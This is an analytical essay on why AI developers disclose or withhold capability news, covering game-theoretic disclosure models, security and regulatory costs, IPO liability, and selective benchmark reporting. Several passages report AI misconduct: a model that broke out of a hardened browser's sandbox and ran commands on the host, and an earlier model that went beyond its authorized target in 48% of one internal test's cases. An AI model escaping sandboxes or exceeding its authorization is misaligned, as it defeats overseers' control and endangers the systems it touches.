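*Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) studies announcements of pending patents. The patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after a company files it. Before then, the company can issue a press release saying it has applied, without technical details. It can't keep the application secret permanently, so its main choice is when competitors find out.

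In their model, an announcement tells a competitor both that it may have to pay for a licence and that the research can succeed. The second part matters more when the two companies' research is similar. Let $\theta$ be the competitor's initial estimate of its chance of success, and let $\tau$ measure how closely its success is tied to the leader's. When the competitor learns that the leader has succeeded, its estimate rises to

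$$(1-\tau)\theta + \tau.$$

Angenendt and Ganglmair plot an example in which $\theta$ is 0.5 and research costs the competitor about 0.33. We can use the example's other values to calculate what the competitor expects to gain from the research.

| Link between the companies' success ($\tau$) | Competitor's estimate of its chance after the announcement | Expected gain from research with no news | Expected gain after the announcement |
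|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.27 | 0.34 |

With a weak link, the competitor would have done the research, but the announcement deters it because it becomes only slightly more optimistic and has less to gain from matching a technology than from being the only company to have it. With a strong link, the competitor would not have tried, but the announcement raises its expected gain just enough to make the research worthwhile.

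The leader must also consider the product market. As in the earlier models of competition, an announcement tends to help the leader if companies respond to a stronger rival by cutting back, and to hurt it if they respond by cutting prices. Angenendt and Ganglmair therefore expected to find more announcements in industries where companies cut back, and in those where companies' research is less similar.

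To test this, they searched American press releases from 2015 to 2021 and found 1,797 in which a company announced its own pending patent. They used the quarterly accounts of listed companies to estimate how firms in each of 310 industries respond to one another. They had no direct measure of how closely companies' research success is linked, so they used the similarity of the product descriptions in companies' annual reports as a proxy.

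At least one company made an announcement in 35.2% of the industries where firms cut back in response to a stronger rival, compared with 29.8% of those where they compete harder. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The evidence is stronger in regressions that account for the share of very small firms, which may announce patents to attract investors. Announcements are also less common where companies' products are more alike, and this link is clearer.

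This evidence supports the idea that companies consider their rivals when they disclose, but it doesn't show that any announcement made a rival quit or hurry. Companies with similar products also tend to compete more intensely, which might explain their silence just as well. The companies in the study had applied for legal protection, which an AI developer with a secret training method lacks.

If the same pattern holds in AI, the leading developers should be reluctant to announce breakthroughs. Their chances of success appear closely linked, as the two companies' separate findings on cryptography suggest, so a developer that hears of another's success has good reason to think it could do the same.

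### Where the AI race differs

Most of these models have only two companies, but an AI developer that discloses progress informs every rival at once, and they may react differently. In the example based on Gill's model, the leader published a result of 0.8 with a spillover of 0.2, and a follower at 0.4 quit. If there were a second follower at 0.45, the same disclosure would raise its result to 0.52. If we keep the threshold at 0.5 for simplicity, the second follower would stay in the race, so the leader would have removed its weaker rival but helped its stronger one. Every remaining company also benefits when a rival quits, but only the leader gives away information to cause it. Deterrence should therefore be less attractive when there are many competitors.

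The AI race also has no obvious finish line. In Kocourek's model, a company with one breakthrough works hardest when it knows its rival is level, because the next breakthrough wins everything. An AI developer that loses the race to one model can still sell its own and start on the next. Kocourek cites Hörner (2004), who studies a race that never ends, in which the leader earns a continuing income. Competition in that race isn't always fiercest when the companies are closest, so news that a rival has drawn level might not make a developer hurry. The AI race would be more like one with a finish line if a developer could gain a lasting advantage, for example by using its models to speed up its own research so much that nobody could catch up.

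Hopenhayn and Squintani come closer to AI development on both points because they allow for many competitors and an endless series of races. But each of their races ends with a patent, and the next one starts from what that patent revealed. AI developers can begin work on their next model without disclosing how they built the last one.

Deterrence also depends on the rival being willing to quit, and a leading AI developer is unlikely to quit just because a competitor is a few months ahead. If no rival will quit, disclosure can only help rivals or make them hurry, so a leader that considers only the effect on its rivals should stay silent. In the models, a rival's haste is bad only for the leader, but in a race with a shared risk of disaster it is bad for everyone. A developer that would never leave the AI race may still abandon one line of research, such as work on a particular kind of chip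 or a specialised product. News of a competitor's success there could persuade it to move its researchers and computing power elsewhere, possibly to a project where it would be a stronger rival.

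## Security and regulatory costs that grow with capability

Thieves, attackers and regulators react to news of a stronger model, just as rivals do, and they react more strongly the better the model is. Under Verrecchia's fixed disclosure cost, the weakest developers stay silent. If the cost rises with capability, the strongest may stay silent.

The risk of theft could make disclosure more costly for more capable developers. Suppose the chance of a serious attempt to steal a model's weights is proportional to the capability its developer has disclosed, and the loss from a theft is proportional to the model's actual capability. The expected loss from full disclosure then grows with the square of capability, so doubling capability quadruples it. Regulation has a similar effect if regulators are more likely to restrict more capable models and those restrictions cost their developers more.

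### When the strongest have the most to lose

Write a developer's capability as $x$, between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Disclosure pays

$$x - kx^2,$$

the audience's estimate minus the cost. The constant $k$ is what disclosure costs the strongest possible developer. A silent developer pays nothing and gets the audience's estimate of silent developers. The numbers in this example are invented, and the outcome depends on $k$.

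| Cost to the strongest developer ($k$) | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Everyone discloses |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Everyone discloses, nobody does, or only the middle does |
| Above 1 | Nobody discloses |

If $k$ is below 0.5, the payoff from disclosing rises with capability over the whole range, so any silent developers must lie below some threshold $s$, with an average capability of $s/2$. The developer at $s$ would get $s(1-ks)$ by disclosing, which is more than $s/2$ because $ks$ is less than a half. It therefore discloses, and so does the next one down, until no developer stays silent. A fixed cost of 0.4 would silence 80% of developers, but a cost that rises with capability to 0.4 for the strongest developer silences none, because the weakest developers face almost no cost.

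Once $k$ passes 0.5, the payoff from disclosing rises with capability to a peak of $1/(4k)$ at a capability of $1/(2k)$, then falls. If everyone is silent, the audience's estimate is 0.5, which is higher than the peak, so no developer gains by disclosing. Full disclosure is also stable if $k$ is at most 1. If the audience assumes any silent developer is the worst type, the payoff from silence is 0, and the payoff from disclosing is $x(1-kx)$, which is never negative.

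In the remaining equilibrium, developers between two levels $a$ and $b$ disclose and both ends stay silent. Developers at $a$ and $b$ must be indifferent. Since the payoff curve is symmetrical around its peak, $a+b=1/k$, and disclosing at either level pays $kab$. This has to equal the average capability of the silent:

$$kab = \frac{a^2+1-b^2}{2(1+a-b)}.$$

Writing $w$ for the width $b-a$ and substituting gives

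$$w^3 - w^2 + \frac{w}{k^2} + \frac{1-2k}{k^2} = 0.$$

For $k$ between 0.5 and 1, the left side is negative at $w=0$, positive at $w=1$, and increasing in between, so there is exactly one solution. The left side is already positive at the width where $b$ would reach 1, so $b$ stays below 1 at the solution. With $k$ at 0.75, developers with capability between 0.38 and 0.96 disclose, and the audience estimates a silent developer's capability at 0.27.

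This equilibrium is a tipping point, so a small difference in how suspicious the audience is at first can decide between complete openness and complete secrecy. If the audience starts by valuing silent developers at 0.30 instead of 0.27, only developers between 0.46 and 0.88 disclose, and the silent ones average 0.38. Once the audience raises its valuation to 0.38, nobody discloses, because a developer can get at most 0.33 by disclosing. If the audience starts at 0.25, only developers below 0.33 stay silent. They average 0.17, and unraveling continues until every developer discloses.

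When $k$ is above 1, full disclosure is impossible because the strongest developer would get $1-k$ by disclosing, which is negative, so it would rather stay silent and be taken for the weakest. It is also impossible for only the developers between $a$ and $b$ to disclose. These cutoffs would again add up to $1/k$, which is now below 1. More developers would therefore be silent above $b$ than below $a$, and silence would no longer suggest weakness. The average silent developer would be above $(1+1/k)/4$, the midpoint between the averages of those two groups. Disclosing yields at most $1/(4k)$, so the developers in the middle would go silent too.

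The example assumes that silent developers face no danger, but thieves may attack them anyway, so $k$ should count only the extra danger that disclosure brings. Outsiders also already know that the leading AI developers have models stronger than their products, so they won't start by assuming that a silent leader is the worst type. When $k$ is between 0.5 and 1, this starting belief favours secrecy.

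### Announcing a dangerous model while restricting it

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed dangerous capabilities in 2026 while limiting who could use them, which suggests that the cost of disclosure was not prohibitive for either company.

In the spring, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, which reports its test results, that it had withheld the model from general release because of the large increase in capabilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the card is 244 pages long and was the company's first for a model it was not selling commercially.

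Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave access to the model to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws first. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens (chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The programmer and blogger Willison thought the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

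OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability for the then-unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

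By 1 September, OpenAI was sure of the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI made the model generally available two days later, 27 days after the first warning, and published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the release. The company at first reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

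In the rising-cost example, the strongest developer discloses only if $1-k$ is at least its payoff from staying silent. The two announcements are therefore evidence that $k$ was below 1, or well below it if audiences would have valued a silent leader highly. But the companies disclosed a carefully chosen part of what they knew, namely how strong the models were and some examples of what they could do. Astra had found two zero-day flaws that OpenAI was still reporting to the software's maintainers, and OpenAI did not publish the details. The companies could bear the cost of revealing a capability level, but that is little evidence about the cost of revealing attacks or training methods.

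Announcing the model publicly also added little risk for Anthropic, which couldn't expect the model's existence to stay secret after sharing it with more than 50 organizations. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, drafts of a blog post had leaked in March, before the announcement. The partners included Google, which builds competing models. Anthropic evidently thought that letting a rival use the model would harm Anthropic less than leaving critical software unrepaired.

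Game theory offers a reason to choose restricted access over both secrecy and general release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that decides when defenders and attackers each get a new AI model. Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only find the flaw and write an exploit. If both sides get the model at once, attackers keep this advantage. If neither gets it, nothing changes. Releasing it to defenders first gives them a head start, and in the game this is also best for the developer, despite the sales it loses by waiting. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model.

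Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of each side's abilities from a panel of language models, so the calibration is weaker evidence than the logic. Their game also assumes that attackers get the new model only when the developer releases it. If an announcement prompted a successful theft, defenders would lose the head start that restricted access was meant to give them. This risk may be why OpenAI's first warning about Astra also listed stronger protection and encryption for the model's weights.

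We also see only the announcements that developers chose to make. If a model's disclosure cost had been too high, its developer would have said nothing, and we would have no case to study.

### Investors and regulators want different news

Investors reward evidence of great capability, while regulators may respond to it with restrictions. In *Silence is safest*, Bond and Zeng (2022) study a company that doesn't know which kind of audience it will face. Their explanation for silence also requires the company to be risk-averse, meaning it will accept a somewhat lower average payoff to avoid a gamble.

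In the following invented case, a developer is equally likely to find that investors or regulators decide its fate.

| Capability | Payoff if investors dominate | Payoff if regulators dominate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Middling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Strong | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |

Suppose that weak and strong developers are equally common and both stay silent. Each audience then reacts to the average of the two, so a silent developer gets 5.5 from investors or 5 from regulators. A strong developer that cared only about averages would disclose, because disclosure averages 5.5 and silence averages 5.25, and unraveling would then expose the weak developer. A sufficiently cautious strong developer stays silent because it prefers a safe 5 or 5.5 to a coin toss between 11 and nothing. The middling developer discloses because it gets 6 from either audience.

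Silence is safe here because companies at opposite extremes both stay silent, which makes a silent company's payoff depend less on what the audience wants, as Bond and Zeng show more generally. More risk-averse companies therefore disclose less. A more risk-averse audience leads companies to disclose more, because silence exposes the audience to risk too. As in the rising-cost example, the result depends on how the audience interprets silence. If it assumed that every silent developer was weak, the strong developer would disclose however risk-averse it was.

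*Silence is Safest*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which the researchers summarize their own work, cites two studies of the predicted pattern. Luca and Smith (2015) found that top business schools were the least likely to publish their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Bederson and colleagues (2017) found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them. Neither the schools nor the restaurants were hiding from a regulator, so the studies are better evidence for the pattern than for the regulatory explanation.

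Bond and Zeng mention the case where a company doesn't know whether its audience is an investor or a regulator, but an AI developer's public statement reaches both, and the developer is uncertain whose reaction will matter more. It is also not obvious that a large company should fear risk, since its shareholders can spread their money over several companies. A developer that one hostile rule could put out of business has more reason to be cautious. We should therefore expect the owner of an exceptional model to say least in the weeks when a new government policy is taking shape.

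### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers have duties under their own safety policies as well as under regulation. These policies set out what a developer will do when a model reaches a given level of danger, so a developer that announces a model has reached that level commits itself to those measures.

OpenAI's conclusion about Astra had immediate consequences. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent, including in training. It later delayed parts of the model's development and release. Customers bore some of the cost, because the company expected the safeguards to interrupt legitimate work. (OpenAI attributes a separate two-week pause in some training to the Hugging Face break-in.)

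A capability threshold that triggers safeguards makes their cost jump instead of rising smoothly. If outsiders enforced the threshold, developers above it might stay silent along with the weakest, as in Wagenhofer's model. But a developer bound by its own commitment must apply the safeguards once it knows it has crossed the threshold, whether or not it tells anyone, so an honest developer saves little by staying silent. It can still avoid the expense by skipping the test or by interpreting an uncertain result as below the threshold.

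Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a recent change to this threshold, which the company could make because it wrote the policy itself.

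Anthropic said in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

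In Grossman's example, buyers who are told "at least six apples" assume there are exactly six, because a seller with more would say so. A developer near a costly threshold wants its number to look low instead of high, so a sceptical reader should take "not yet 2" to mean almost 2. That reader would have come very close to METR's figure without seeing the private report.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the organization's later assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the threshold had been crossed, in a comment thezvi quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

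Anthropic let METR see the private figures and publish its disagreement, which a company determined to hide information would not have done. But it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company's stated purpose was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, called the material commercially sensitive and said that publishing it might give others a "roadmap". This cost also grows with capability, because a rival gains more from learning how to double the pace of research than from learning how to raise it by a tenth.

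### Lawsuits and share sales

Disclosing a danger can also affect later lawsuits. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care against risks it knew or should have known about. A published test result makes it hard for the company to deny that it knew. Silence gives only partial protection, because courts can order a company to hand over its internal documents. *Disclosing to informed traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2021) notes that American accounting standard-setters list litigation among the costs of voluntary disclosure, alongside competition and weaker bargaining positions.

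A company that sells shares to the public takes on further risks. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement. It made the announcement under a rule that permits only a bare notice, and gave neither the number of shares nor their price. In November, the company sold $81 billion of shares at $83 each, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

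Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, buyers of registered shares can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or left out an important fact it needed. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. thezvi suggests this may explain why Anthropic has not published a counterpart to OpenAI's log-perplexity chart. If Anthropic had the figure before the sale, a buyer could ask why its S-1 registration statement did not include it. He adds that Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December, 25 days after trading began, during which a newly listed company avoids saying much beyond what is in its prospectus.

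During the quiet period, Anthropic announced the pretraining delay, which it had already mentioned in its filing, and published the joint statement on cryptography nine days before the end date. The law seems to constrain disclosure most when the facts are new to investors. Waiting until 14 December would not remove the Section 11 risk, because liability depends on what the registration statement should have contained when the shares went on sale.

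The risk of liability also depends on whether the news is good or bad, because Section 11 compensates buyers for a fall in the value of their shares. If Anthropic revealed a model so good that its shares rose, the buyers would have lost nothing. They would have a better case if the price fell on news that the company had known of a serious danger, or had known that it was behind a rival. Section 11 therefore discourages a newly listed developer from revealing bad news that it had before the sale, but does little to discourage it from revealing good news.

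The law can also change how a company speaks about itself. Amodei has publicly urged the industry to slow down, but thezvi quotes the S-1's statement that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic also requires most employees to schedule share sales well in advance. Mint reports that this policy should let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more freely, because staff cannot trade on it at short notice. More employees may then know about unreleased models, and any of those employees could leak what they know.

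### Revealing danger to obtain rules

A developer may also want regulators to react. If disclosing a danger leads to rules that bind every developer, the discloser pays its share of the cost, but the rules also slow its rivals. A developer that already pays for strong safeguards gains most, because the rules force its competitors to start paying for them.

OpenAI cited safety as a reason for publishing its log-perplexity chart. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed his concern about informing competitors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, hoped the field would agree to common limits.

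The rising-cost example shows how much this motive could matter. When $k$ is 1.2, only complete silence is possible. If slowing rivals offsets a third of each developer's loss, the effective cost falls to 0.8, and full disclosure and complete silence are both possible. If it offsets 60%, the effective cost falls to 0.48 and everyone discloses.

The motive has limits because rivals enjoy any benefit of a safer industry without making the disclosure, and a government may restrict only the developer that disclosed. The motive also makes the disclosure less believable, since a company that gains from strict rules has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Regulators should want evidence they can check in this case, as they should when a company fears strict rules and has a reason to play the danger down.

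### What the law requires, and how developers respond

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require some disclosure, but none makes a developer publish the capability of its best unreleased model.

| Law | What officials learn before a model's release | What the public learns before release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and serious safety incidents | How the developer says it manages that risk |
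| New York's RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours | The developer's general safety policy |
| EU AI Act | That a model meant for the EU market has passed a threshold for "systemic risk", or will do so | Nothing about the particular model |

SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer deploys it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which helps supply the ban on lying that the unraveling argument assumes. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach.

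The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. But the Act mostly governs models that developers place on the European market, and it exempts those used only for research and development before their release, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

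Economists have long suspected that such rules crowd out voluntary disclosure. If the audience can learn most of what it wants to know from a mandatory report, silence about the rest looks less suspicious. More developers then stay silent at the same disclosure cost, as in the earlier example of noisy tests.

Banerjee and colleagues show that the effect can reverse when investors have information of their own. For example, traders in AI shares might learn about a silent company from leaks or chip orders, and its share price then partly reflects what they know. When a mandatory report is good, traders rely less on these private sources. A strong company that was staying silent because disclosure is costly can then count less on traders to discover its strength, so it has more reason to disclose.

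Their second mechanism depends on investors not knowing whether the company has any news. Betting against a silent company is risky if it may turn out to be excellent, so its shares can trade for more than they are worth. Better public information reduces this overpricing, which makes silence less rewarding.

Mandatory disclosure therefore tends to encourage voluntary disclosure when disclosure is costly or outsiders doubt that the company is informed, and to replace it when disclosure costs little and companies almost certainly have the information. Banerjee and colleagues place research results in the first group, because news arrives irregularly and can help competitors. An AI developer's methods and its tests for dangerous abilities seem to belong there too, while general benchmark scores are closer to the second. In their model, though, the disclosure cost is fixed and companies with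 the best news always disclose it, so the model may not hold for a developer whose cost rises steeply with capability.

Both mechanisms also require investors to see the mandatory report, but California's summaries of internal risk go to officials in confidence. These summaries could encourage openness more simply, because a developer that has already told the state about a dangerous model has less to fear from the state's reaction when it tells the public. They would not reduce the risk that public disclosure attracts thieves.

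## Claims that outsiders cannot check

Unraveling requires claims that outsiders can verify. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban does not cover claims about how good a developer's next model is. A weak developer can make such claims as easily as a strong one, so how much a developer can credibly disclose depends on the evidence it can show.

### From proofs to promises

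A machine-checked proof is the easiest claim to verify. The developer writes the proof in a formal language, and a program that anyone can rerun confirms every step. But the proof doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, or how much people helped. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, includes a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. Mathematicians can check the argument by reading it, but OpenAI says only that Astra "helped establish" the result.

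The next kind of claim is a score from an independent tester that runs the model itself and keeps the questions private. Outsiders have to trust the tester, but it usually has less reason than the developer to overstate the model's performance.

A developer's own table of scores is harder to check. Once Astra was on sale, outsiders could repeat the public tests in OpenAI's table, but not the "Internal Design Tasks", because only OpenAI has the questions. The table does include some unfavorable results, and a company that publishes these gives readers some reason to trust its favorable ones. For example, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

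Statements about unreleased models are at the bottom, unless the developer lets an outside evaluator in.

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What the developer can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Every step | Failed attempts and human help |
| Score from an independent tester | The result, if they trust the tester | Earlier versions that did worse |
| Developer's own table | Public tests, once the model is on sale | Tests it left out, and the content of internal ones |
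| Statement about an unreleased model | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

A claim that a model can't do something is harder to prove than a claim that it can, because one success proves an ability but no number of failures rules it out. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that safety claims require this kind of evidence of absence. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in one internal test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even 300 trials without a violation would be consistent with a true rate of 1%.

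Researchers rarely check one another's safety claims either. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny and he coded it alone.

### Reporting the best of many tries

An accurate score can still mislead if the developer picked it from many. In Milgrom's salesman model, the buyer knows how many pieces of data the salesman has, but outsiders usually don't know how many times an AI developer ran a test or how many versions of the model it tried.

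Suppose a developer runs $n$ tests and reports only the best result. To isolate the effect of selection, let the results be pure noise, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The best result is below $x$ only if all $n$ results are, which has probability $x^n$. The expected best result is therefore

$$\int_0^1 x \cdot n x^{n-1}\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

That gives 0.5 for one test, 0.8 for four and 0.9 for nine, although the model is the same throughout.

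An audience that knows $n$ can correct for this. Suppose each score is the model's true quality plus this noise, and the developer reports a best score of 1.2. If it ran one test, the audience should subtract 0.5 and estimate the quality at 0.7. If it ran nine, the audience should subtract 0.9 and estimate 0.3. The second estimate is more precise, with a standard deviation of 0.09 instead of 0.29, because the best of nine results is nearly always close to the maximum. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show in *Strategic Sample Selection* that selection makes data more informative for some kinds of noise and less informative for others.

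If the audience believes that a developer ran one test when the developer actually ran nine, the audience overestimates the model by 0.4. If the audience knows only that half of developers run one test and half run nine, and the score gives no clue which, it subtracts 0.7 from every developer's score. Developers that ran nine tests then look 0.2 better than they are, and those that ran one look 0.2 worse.

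The honest developers then have a reason to run more tests too. If each test costs 0.02, a developer gains from running up to six, because a seventh would raise its expected best score by less than 0.02. An audience that knows the cost can work out that each developer runs six tests and correct for that. The audience is then not misled, but each developer has spent 0.10 on five extra tests that it needs only because the others run them.

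Real audiences may not correct for manipulation as well as the theory predicts. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested a related model in the laboratory, where some participants played researchers who could manipulate their samples and others played evaluators. The researchers behaved as the theory predicts, but the evaluators did not. Researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample, although in theory it should sometimes have hurt them.

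Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few developers privately test multiple versions of their models and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta privately tested 27 versions there in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

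The researchers measured the advantage by entering two identical copies of one model on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, but the identical copies are good evidence that luck alone can move a model several places.

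Outsiders can't see $n$, so *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before luck might explain its published lead. That number depends on how similar the versions are. A developer would get only one chance at a lucky score from 27 identical versions, but 27 chances from unrelated ones. In the paper's illustrative cases, 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones.

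In one analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 claims that one developer's model was better than another's ranked just below it lacked statistical support, even assuming nobody had hidden anything. Ordinary noise was therefore a bigger problem there than selection. The claim for first place did have statistical support under that assumption. But if its developer had tried 27 versions, the lead would be convincing only if the versions' scores had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after further corrections, and outsiders cannot measure that correlation.

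Requiring developers to publish $n$ would help, but Yang and Chen warn that the count alone is not enough, because their correction doesn't cover cases where a developer used early scores to design later versions.

There is also some evidence against widespread manipulation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated capabilities on tests whose results leading developers had publicized with their estimated capabilities on other tests. It found no statistically significant sign that developers optimize for particular tests or report scores strategically. But it counted a test as publicized if any of eight developers had published a score on it even once, so the comparison could easily miss a developer that reports only its best-scoring version of a model.

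### One model, two true scores

A developer can also choose the conditions of a test. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which created the test, ran the model itself and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, using features that OpenAI had designed. Astra's score also varied with its reasoning effort, a setting for how much it reasons before acting.

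| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

Five weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard conditions understate its models' performance. It reported that the same two features had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses these features in its own products, so a customer might reasonably care more about the higher score. Someone comparing developers needs the lower one, because ARC Prize tests every company's model with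 the same standard harness.

Each score is accurate, but comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead readers. OpenAI listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed in a footnote that it had run Astra with its own harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness and that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without saying so. The two figures suggest a gain of 92 points, but the gain on the standard harness was 55 points.

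OpenAI says the scores in its table are the highest at any effort setting, so readers know it selected them. They can correct for the selection on this test because ARC Prize published the results for both harnesses at all six effort settings. Readers could not correct for it if OpenAI had run the test privately on an unreleased model.

### What buyers do with partial information

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones ("lemons"). Buyers will pay only for average quality, so sellers of the best products leave, average quality falls and buyers pay even less. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose AI systems in such a market.

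Researchers recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, but the researchers did not tell participants how many.

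With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw each system's accuracy label, but a third of the lemons also had high accuracy labels. Full disclosure added a label for the quality of each system's training data, which exposed every lemon. The researchers tested full disclosure only with nine lemons.

Without disclosure, participants learned little from experience. They used the AI systems too rarely when lemons (low-quality systems) were scarce and too often when lemons were common. Partial disclosure did not change how often they used the systems, but it helped them avoid lemons when they did.

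| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high label is good | Extra coins per task with partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 36 |
| 6 | 67% | 24 |
| 9 | 25% | 8 (could be chance) |

We calculated the middle column from the experiment's design, and it shows why the labels lost their value. The labels were equally accurate in all three groups, but when nearly every system was a lemon, most systems with a high label were lemons too. Similarly, a good test score is weaker evidence that an AI model is good if many poor models can achieve it.

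Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per task. But participants delegated only 58% of decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have delegated too little because they were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI. A strong developer that proves its quality may therefore gain fewer customers than the theory assumes.

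This experiment used simulated sellers that could not choose what to disclose, so its results are evidence about audiences, not developers. The labels were also always accurate, whereas a real developer may exaggerate.

### Why developers boast and keep secrets

Exaggeration can encourage concealment. In an invented example, half of developers have an unreleased model worth 10 to investors, and the other half have one worth 2. Any developer can announce that it has a great model. If false announcements carried a heavy penalty, only the strong developers would make them, and investors would value each at 10. Without a penalty, the weak developers make the same announcement, and investors value everyone at the average, 6. Exaggeration therefore raises each weak developer's valuation by 4 and lowers each strong developer's by the same amount.

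A strong developer could still prove its claim by publishing detailed evidence. But if rivals could use that evidence to reduce the developer's value from 10 to 5, it would do better with an unsupported announcement, which gives it 6. It therefore makes an unsupported announcement, as the other developers do, and keeps its evidence secret.

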